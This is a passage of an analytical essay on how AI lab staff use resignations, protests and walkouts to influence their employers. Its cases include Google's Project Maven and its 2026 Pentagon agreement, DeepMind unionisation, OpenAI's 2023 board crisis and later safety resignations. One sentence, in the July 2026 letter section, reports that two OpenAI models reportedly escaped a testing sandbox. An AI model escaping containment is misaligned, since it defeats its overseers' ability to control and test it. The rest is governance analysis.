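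Similar doubts apply to the most striking figure from the research. Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* reports that countries had about a 7.5% chance of stopping backsliding when people used only elections, courts and legislation, and a 51.7% chance when a civil resistance movement also used tactics such as strikes and boycotts. Its author works for the Horizons Project, which conceived and supported Pinckney and Trilling's study. Movements may well help, but they also form more easily where the opposition is strong and the police are restrained, and those countries were already more likely to stop backsliding.

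South Korea in December 2024 is the example that looks most like a bargaining threat. After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the country's Confederation of Trade Unions threatened an indefinite general strike unless he lifted it. The demand was narrow, he could meet it at once, and the losses from a strike would have been hard to ignore. Yoon lifted martial law within hours, but parliament had already voted to end it, so nobody can tell how much the strike threat contributed.

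For an AGI project, the most useful finding in this research is probably that verbal protest has a weak record. The Chicago scientists' petition is consistent with this, since it asked for a great deal without withholding any work. The success of noncooperation is harder to apply to an AGI project, because a government that is wearing down its courts needs thousands of officials to comply for years where the public can watch them, while leaders who want one forbidden training run need a few dozen people for a few months.

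### What AI specialists say they would do

Another approach is to ask people in advance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 American AI professionals in 2019 and published the results in 2020. Most were positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. They were more comfortable with humanitarian uses than with battlefield ones.

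At the time, this was a useful correction to the idea that Silicon Valley as a whole refused to work with the military. It is much weaker evidence about a state AGI project, because the survey was small, most AI professionals are not key staff by any definition, and the questions were about military work in general. Someone who is glad to work for the Pentagon may still refuse to start a run that a safety board has forbidden, and that willingness to do military work may make the refusal more persuasive, as it did when David Parnas left the Star Wars computing panel.

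Stated willingness to refuse is also a poor guide to action, even among people who have done much more than fill in a questionnaire. Hans Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb lasted only a few months, and many of the scientists who pledged to refuse Star Wars money would never have applied for it. A scientist who refuses to work on a real project may lose a salary, a security clearance and the respect of colleagues who think a rival is about to win, none of which is at risk in a survey.

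Surveys can also underestimate how many people would resign. When a pollster asks whether they would resign, most people probably imagine resigning alone, so an engineer who says no may still be willing to leave with fifteen others. In the invented example of 200 key staff, a survey could accurately report that only eight people (4%) would resign whatever anyone else did, yet fail to predict the walkout in which 170 eventually leave.

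A better survey would ask how many colleagues would have to commit before the respondent did. The answers would give a rough version of Granovetter's curve, though he warned that thresholds are hard to measure in advance. If staff saw the results, they might discover that far more of their colleagues were ready to leave than they had thought, which could set off a walkout. If only the leaders saw them, they would know how few people they had to reassure or frighten to prevent one. A government running a secret project is much more likely to allow a survey whose results go only to the leaders.

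### Slow losses and fast decisions

Across the different kinds of study, what people withhold matters a lot. Waldinger found that departments suffered lasting damage when they lost their scientists, whether or not those scientists had said anything. Pinckney and Trilling found that insiders did better by ceasing to cooperate than by objecting. Weisband and Franck put their hopes in public explanation, and the Watergate case supports them, but in that case the explanation reached a Congress and press that could act on it.

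These studies describe effects on different timescales. In the research on scientists' deaths and dismissals, the damage builds slowly and lasts for decades, which would hardly worry a leader who expects to finish within a year. Refusal can work in hours if it interrupts something the leader needs that day. A walkout from an AGI project could cause both kinds of loss, but the interruption is what gives staff their leverage. Neither coauthors' publications nor counts of political tactics can show how long that interruption would last, because it depends on how many people can run the next training job and how long a capable replacement would take to learn it.

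## Google staff and military AI, from Project Maven to 2026

In 2018 Google's staff pushed the company out of a Pentagon AI programme with a letter, some resignations and a lot of bad publicity. They tried again in 2026, over a much broader agreement, and failed. Because both protests took place at the same company, comparing them shows more clearly what staff leverage depends on than comparing scientists from different countries and decades.

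### The protest that worked

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. People labelled objects in a large set of images, and engineers used the labelled images to train image-recognition models. The models picked out likely vehicles, buildings and people in new footage so that analysts could look at those first. The early models covered 38 kinds of object. Google supplied machine-learning software and some engineers. The company called the work non-offensive, but analysts also use drone footage to find targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maven as part of the targeting process.

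Most of Google's staff learned about the Project Maven contract from colleagues or the press early in 2018. By April more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it and adopt an enforceable policy against ever building "warfare technology". In mid-May Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen people were resigning, some over the ethics of the work and others over how executives had handled their concerns. Google replied that the contract was only a test.

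On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It cited the principles, but it also lacked some government certifications the work required.

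A dozen resignations from a workforce of about 85,000 can hardly have slowed Google. Executives were probably more worried about further resignations, recruitment and the company's image. Google had told its staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million, so the cost of conceding (*C* in the earlier bargaining formula) was tiny, and even a fairly weak threat could work.

A smaller protest that year was closer to a refusal. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", which keeps a customer's data on machines physically cut off from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military work. Managers postponed the feature, but Google later built an isolated version of its cloud for secret government work.

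### Maven without Google

Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired, which gave the Pentagon months to find other suppliers. Palantir took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Maven has since grown from a tool for tagging video into a system that puts satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on a shared map and helps officers choose targets. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. By then more than 20,000 people were using the system. The Pentagon has also used Maven to run Anthropic's models in classified settings.

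The new limit is more than 140 times what Google said its contract was worth, although the two contracts cover different work over different periods. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long Google's exit delayed Maven, and any delay had no obvious effect on the programme's growth.

### How Google came back to military work

Google had made promises about military AI before Maven. When it bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would ever use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI the company built. The agreement was close to a formal veto, but according to Lovely the board met only once, in 2015. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google gave them and their staff higher salaries and more stock, and they stayed.

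Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, later said that he would not expect such a board to make the right choice in a real crisis, and that he had decided to earn the trust of Google's executives instead. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner 2026) quotes this remark and draws the opposite lesson, arguing that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but has stock, friendships and a career at stake and doesn't have to explain decisions to anyone.

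The next big protest concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Employees held sit-ins against it in April 2024, and Google fired about 50 people. The organizers said some of them had only been watching. If so, the firings were an even stronger warning to anyone considering another protest.

On February 4, 2025, Hassabis and another executive announced new AI principles without the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Google would weigh each case and go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Hassabis has since said that nothing about the principles changed. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, disagrees, arguing that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

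In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept terms allowing "any lawful use" of their systems. In February Google dropped out of a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. But in late April the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

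Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. By early May the number had reached about a thousand, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. The researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement or the letter, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. Turner heard about the agreement's signing from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

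The agreement includes a statement that nobody should use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

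### The union and its "research strikes"

In May The Guardian reported that DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionize. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, set up an independent ethics body, and give individual employees the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would protect the person who refuses, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

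If Google said no, the organizers were considering protests and "research strikes". According to The Guardian's description, which Lovely quotes, staff would stop the work most likely to improve products such as Gemini, but continue with minor updates so that managers would not notice. Managers would know what the strikers wanted because the demand was public, but the slowdown would be covert, so they could not easily tell how many people had joined. Neither could a colleague who was waiting for fifteen others to go first. Research also progresses unevenly, so it might take months to distinguish a strike from a run of bad luck.

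The vote in May did not give the union bargaining rights. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on December 1 that a formal election among the 1,200 staff in London was still to come. The union needs more yes votes than no votes, and its organizers hope that over half of the office will take part. DeepMind's managers first argued that unions were undemocratic. They now argue that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

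The managers' second argument is much better than their first. When British law forces an employer to recognize a union, it guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The union can bargain over anything else only if the employer agrees. The staff could therefore win the election and still have no right to refuse military work, though they would have an organization to plan their next step with.

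Google has made organizing somewhat easier, but not by choice. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the company agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### Two resignations and a search for allies

René Mayrhofer joined Google in 2017 as director of Android platform security and later became a principal engineer, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. His farewell note, dated May 18, became public in June. He wrote that he was a pacifist and had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He also complained that executives were approving military deals with little internal discussion.

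Mayrhofer had an unusually good outside option. He was already a professor at an Austrian university, and TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* reports that he did not depend on Google financially. But he worked on phone security, so the Pentagon could use Gemini just as well without him.

Alex Turner guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few stars drive its AI teams, but that losing ten of the right people, or even one, might matter. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

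Turner describes a campaign that began in February, two months before Google signed. He posted arguments against "any lawful use" terms in an internal discussion channel, partly so that worried colleagues would see they were not alone. More than 125 people reacted to one message with a heart. He noted their names and approached them privately, and within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a bad deal. Several senior employees indicated they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

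This was a neat solution to the "pluralistic ignorance" that had isolated the younger scientists in Chicago in 1945. Adding a heart takes almost no effort, but 125 hearts on one message show everyone in the channel how many people agree. Turner says he had to do it this way partly because Google discouraged organizing directly through its large internal channels.

Turner also wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for. He expected that if Dean only told Pichai not to sign a bad contract, the result would be a bad contract that looked a little better. So he took holiday and wrote a 25-page proposal. It would require human control over each use of force and forbid the use of AI to profile people in bulk. The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to a review body that would advise on contracts. Executives could override the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose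 any overrides.

Dean went further in public than any other Google executive. In March he signed a legal brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He also met Turner for lunch, but did not take up a suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never told Turner what they thought of it. The agreement Google signed contained no binding limits.

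Turner concludes from the terms that Dean probably never threatened to leave. That is plausible, but Dean may have made a threat that Pichai didn't believe or feared less than a fight with the government. Turner describes private conversations only briefly and says readers cannot verify his account of them.

By early August Dean had left with three colleagues to found a start-up. Pichai had held several meetings to try to keep them, so Turner was evidently right that Google valued Dean highly. But the team said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up, and no public evidence connects their decision with the Pentagon. Dean's departure was therefore a great loss to Google but put no pressure on it over military work.

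Turner had relied on one person because he thought Google could break up a larger group. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt each other and stay. Google's response to DeepMind's founders in 2017 makes this easy to believe. But a plan that depends on one person fails if that person refuses, and Turner had no comparable second candidate.

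Outside allies did not help either. At a conference in Paris in February, leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI said they would poll their members on a statement supporting Anthropic, but according to Turner the poll never took place. Turner left Google after the agreement became public, without another job to go to. When he published his account in the summer, he knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had resigned over the agreement.

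### October, and what Google conceded

Two researchers' departures in October drew attention to Google's oversight of its military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). EconoTimes also cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, explained her reasons in the most detail. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and became uneasy as she learned about Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began a "sick-out" the day after the classified agreement became public in April, using sick leave and holiday to avoid working. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

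Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives. Other staff challenged the clause, saying it could silence warnings about AI safety. In early November, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google had promised to ease the terms for new employees. By December the company was looking at changing existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn.

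So a public resignation won a change to the clause in 2026, but not what Liguori had resigned over, and the Pentagon agreement stayed in place. Google gave up very little by changing the clause, and keeping it was embarrassing.

### Why the same methods failed

People at Google usually attribute the failure to bigger military contracts, more replaceable staff, tougher managers and rivals willing to take the work. The evidence supports some of these explanations much better than others.

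The money from the contract probably mattered least. In 2025 the Pentagon had given Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, far more than Google's share of Maven but only about 0.05% of the roughly $400 billion annual revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Refusing had also become much riskier since 2018, when Google could drop Maven without expecting the government to retaliate against the rest of its business. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for rejecting similar terms, and Turner points out that Google also had monopoly cases to worry about.

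Engineers may be more afraid to protest than they were because they are easier to replace, but that doesn't explain why Google ignored researchers it badly wanted to keep. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers, and that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers. She is probably right about most of Google's workforce, but much less so about DeepMind. Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years and that its managers worry about people leaving. The dozen people who resigned in 2018 were not obviously hard to replace, yet their side won.

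The protest was also much smaller. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in early 2018. The share who signed fell from about 3.5% in 2018 to 0.3% in April 2026, or about 0.5% if the letter did reach a thousand signatures. Nearly 1,000 Google employees had also signed a joint letter with OpenAI staff earlier in the year, so the April share probably understates opposition. Still, Pichai could reasonably doubt that a mass walkout was coming.

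Managers had helped to keep the protest small. Laura Nolan says that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2024 dismissals made joining in riskier, and the silence about the 2026 negotiations meant that many people did not know there was anything to protest. "Management resolve" is a slightly misleading name for this explanation, because executives were more determined in 2026 but had also spent years making it harder for staff to find each other.

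Competitors were willing to do the work in 2018 too, and Palantir took over Maven, so their willingness can't explain why the first protest succeeded and the second failed. The difference was that by 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could present its agreement as normal and a refusal as reckless.

The type of contract probably matters at least as much as any of these four explanations. Maven and the drone contest that Google abandoned in February were specific tasks that people could picture. Under an "any lawful use" agreement, the military decides later what to use the model for, on networks that most Google employees cannot see. An engineer who would refuse to work on weapons or help choose targets may therefore never learn that the model is being used for either.

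### When the company leaves and the programme stays

Even the 2018 protest achieved only half of what many signers probably wanted. It ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. Turner accepts that if Google had insisted on his proposal in 2026, the Pentagon would have refused it and xAI would still have supplied its models. He hoped a refusal by Google would encourage other companies to resist, but that benefit is much less certain.

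Key staff on a state AGI project would be harder to replace than those on Maven, but the project's leaders would also lose more by giving in to them. Palantir could take over Maven because many companies knew how to build image-recognition software. Far fewer people know how to train a frontier model, so the government might have no replacements ready if most of the key staff left. Google's executives could satisfy their staff by giving up a small contract with an outside customer. Leaders of a state project would have to delay or give up their own programme, which makes *C* much larger.

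The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the brief Dean and other Google employees had signed added to their doubts. The officials feared that the company might back out again. Turner thinks his campaign contributed to this hesitation, since he had recruited almost half of the signers from Google DeepMind.

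The hesitation did not last, and the government's solution was to buy from more companies. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and seven others, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said the department would never again depend on a single AI provider. The Soviet bomb project had protected itself similarly by giving the same task to two groups of scientists. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can keep working if it loses one to a staff revolt, although only a few of the eight train their own frontier models.

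## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the safety resignations since

In November 2023, 747 staff of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed a letter threatening to leave, and the directors gave in within two days of receiving it. This is the clearest case so far of an AI company's staff winning by threatening to leave together, whereas Google's executives could disregard a thousand signatures in 2026. But OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring back a chief executive dismissed by the board, which was the company's main formal safeguard.

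### The board's power

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board still governed everything it did, including the commercial business added in 2019. The directors did not answer to shareholders, and the company's charter gave them a primary duty to humanity (Fortune, 2023). Most of them were independent and held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted in its statement announcing the dismissal. Microsoft had promised to invest as much as $13 billion but could not tell the board what to do.

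The board could therefore remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, without anyone else's approval. This power was broader than a veto over a single training run, and much less precise. Four directors used it: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University.

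The board's statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which made its job harder. It did not accuse him of building anything dangerous. Most of the detail came out in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had collected evidence against him in a document for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The document was 52 pages long. Toner attributed the removal to a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, as quoted in Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Altman told the court that he was honest.

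This mattered for safety because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe to release. But the connection was indirect, and the board did very little to explain it to staff.

### November 17 to 22

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and announced it the next day. Microsoft learned of it about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chairman, and he quit that evening.

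On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, leaving them to guess the reason. The same day, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Microsoft's lawyers were already preparing the paperwork for a new company that could hire anyone who left.

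Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit, and would also hire any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

The staff letter appeared on Monday, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signers called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft unit, which had a position for every OpenAI employee. They would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, two new lead directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the letter. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed,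 according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them, so he was demanding his own removal from the board. The other three directors held out, and a person close to the talks said they were prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit.

Just after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman to return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. On Wednesday the share sale was set to go ahead again, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. A week later Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board.

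### Why 747 people signed

Some of the 97% of staff who signed the letter had doubts about Altman or had helped to remove him. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. His shares, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, gave him another reason to want it to survive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for the risks of AGI, told the jury she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Both could sign without thinking that Altman had behaved well, because they expected most of their colleagues to leave, and supporting the board would have left them with a company that had almost no staff.

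Murati had given Sutskever much of the material for his memo, yet her name came first on the staff letter, Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She still stood by her criticisms in 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. But she described her concerns as purely about management. Toner testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the wind". Staff who heard only that four directors had turned on Altman might have reacted differently if they had known the complaints came from his own deputies.

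Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, possibly more, at a valuation of $86 billion. If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Fortune (2023) judged the deal almost certain to fail unless Altman came back.

The planned share sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back at OpenAI and a rather weak one to follow him to Microsoft, where they would have lost the sale. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reported that staff told Business Insider they had not wanted to go, partly because of the money and partly because they thought Microsoft was bureaucratic. The technology writer Sohail, drawing on similar reporting, says a former employee called the plan a bluff and others had felt pressure to sign the letter.

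Employees were under pressure to sign because those who hadn't became easier to identify as the count rose, and Altman would be their boss again if he won. In the threshold model, people hold back because joining early is risky, but by Monday afternoon at OpenAI the risk was in not joining.

Executives did much of the organizing too. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman's return, which showed everyone how many colleagues agreed. Hearts on a message at Google in 2026 gave Alex Turner a similar indication of his colleagues' views, but he was an ordinary researcher approaching people privately. OpenAI's staff had their leadership team negotiating on their side, backed by Microsoft's chief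 executive.

### Why the board gave in

The directors could not run OpenAI without its staff and had no replacements. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that after the dismissal the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The merger might have given the board a second workforce, but it did not happen.

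It is less obvious that the directors minded losing the company. In their letter, staff accused them of saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". A threatened walkout gives staff almost no leverage over leaders who think like this, because *L* in the bargaining formula, the loss those leaders expect from a walkout, is close to zero. A board that feared AGI could reasonably have preferred an OpenAI without staff to one it could not oversee.

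Microsoft's offer took that choice away. If the staff moved there together, the same people would go on building the same kind of models for a company with no nonprofit board above it. The directors would have wrecked OpenAI without slowing AGI down very much. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission, and said it made the threat to leave much more credible. The offer therefore raised both *p*, the chance of a walkout, and the harm the directors expected from one.

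Microsoft seems to have been serious about hiring Altman and his team. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the legal work for the new subsidiary was done within 24 hours and that Microsoft estimated bringing them over could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Staff who disliked Microsoft also had other places to go. Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, including those whose US visas depended on their jobs, Fortune (2023) reported. Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that they would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI.

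Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories were bluffing. It may not have mattered, because OpenAI would have lost more than 370 people even if only half had left. The demand was also easy to grant and verify, and the staff plainly preferred to stay if they got it. By conceding, the independent directors gave up influence over a company that did not pay them and in which they held no shares, but a head of government who gave in to the staff of a national project might lose office.

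Most of these conditions would be missing from a state AGI project that had absorbed the whole frontier. Its staff would have no outside employer like Microsoft to join. They would earn salaries, with no share sale to unite them, and secrecy rules would stop them from showing their support in public. OpenAI's executives also helped the staff organize against the board, whereas the state project's staff, after an override, would have to organize against the executives, or at least without their help.

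### When staff side against the safeguard

This is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that staff will stand behind a safety board. The board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it, but lost to the employees. In a later podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, according to California Insider.

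The same thing could happen in a state project. Suppose a board forbids a training run, and the engineers who have spent a year preparing it think the board is timid, or that a rival country is about to win. They might threaten to leave unless the project's leaders override the veto. Leaders who already wanted to override it would welcome the threat, because they could present the override as the only way to keep the project together. Staff have this leverage because they are hard to replace, however much or little they care about safety.

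In their letter, OpenAI's staff complained about how the board had acted and its failure to provide any written evidence. They also wrote proudly of the company's safety work, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were hostile to safety oversight. Nadella could not get a clear explanation either and described the affair as "amateur city". If the board had published Sutskever's 52 pages on the first day, it might have kept some of the staff on its side, though the share sale and the Microsoft offer would still have given them reasons to oppose it. A board inside a secret project might not be allowed to publish anything, and could explain a veto only to staff with the right clearances.

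The new board was also a weaker safeguard than the old one. Nadella acknowledged rejecting some candidates for it and approving others. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he did not think that "the challenge was safety". GeekWire adds that he opposed two people over their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that a candidate he suggested later joined the board, although he said the directors could have ignored him. Campbell testified that the new members lacked the safety experience of the old ones. The trial did not settle whether any of this was proper. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

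### Why a pause could drive staff away

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay written after the crisis, applies the lesson of the crisis to companies that promise to stop development if their models become too dangerous. Such a pause would immediately leave the people who train the largest models without their usual work. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they can rally other employees, and OpenAI's staff had just shown that this works. If they leave instead, they take their skills and inside knowledge to laboratories that have not paused. The company that paused falls behind, and the dangerous work continues elsewhere, perhaps with less care. A company that foresees this has a strong reason never to pause.

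The essay recommends making a pause less of a shock. A company could warn staff early, perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause within the year. It could also keep an up-to-date plan of who would do what, offer paid leave to unhappy employees, and agree with its competitors to pause at the same time. One reader suggested paying employees mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause. This fits OpenAI's case better than the other measures, because employees who own a share of future profits get poorer whenever the company pauses.

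Readers disagreed about how hard the rest would be. One proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join when a pause began. Another thought this would be easier than it sounds, because software companies reorganize all the time and the people who keep the servers running hardly care what the servers are doing. A more pessimistic reader expected rivals to train new specialists, or replace them with AI, while the careful company paid its own specialists to do something else.

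The essay was about private companies, and a state monopoly would remove much of the problem. Staff who disliked a pause would have no domestic rival to join and no shares that lost value when training stopped. Concentrating the work in one project would therefore make it harder for staff to punish leaders for an override or a board for a veto.

### The safety staff leave OpenAI

People who wanted OpenAI to slow down had much less leverage than Altman's supporters. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had been working on AGI safety were left. Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned in May. They had led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had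 "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several more employees left over the summer, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Because the departures, about 14 in all, were spread over months, OpenAI never had to choose between conceding and losing everyone at once. The researchers also could not easily stop the work they objected to, since the company could still train its next model without them, only with less research on how to control it. Their leaving does hurt the company, because AGI safety researchers had devised some of the best methods for making existing models behave, but it affects later products more than the next training run.

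OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left and let some of its members continue similar work elsewhere in the company. It set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. Criticism from the people leaving may have encouraged both steps. But the company continued its shift towards products and opposed a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Late that year it broke up Campbell's team, which had been preparing for AGI. It offered the members other jobs, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

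Kokotajlo thought the decisive moment had come earlier, when directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats in 2023. He regretted not leaving before then. He also gave an insider's account of the selection effect, warning that those who remained would judge what was reasonable by the views of the majority around them.

Kokotajlo did help win one concession. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. He refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise. The company gave up a gag that had become embarrassing but kept its plans, as Google did two years later. The concession still mattered because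 people who resigned afterwards could tell their colleagues why, whereas Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos never learned why he had left.

### A letter from 1,100 employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

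This letter had more signatures than the one that saved Altman's job, but its signers came from several companies with far larger workforces, and none of them threatened to leave. They were also writing to a government, not to their employers. Some of them ran the companies whose pace they wanted to moderate. Such leaders may sincerely want a limit that binds everyone, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. But an employee risks very little by signing alongside the boss, so the number of signatures is almost no evidence of how many would resign.

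In the letter, senior people across the industry backed the idea of pacing, and earlier safety resignations had not brought it that support. But the letter did not lead the administration to regulate the companies instead of partnering with them.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, with only the last four months at Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He told Axios for its *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had not seen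 Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

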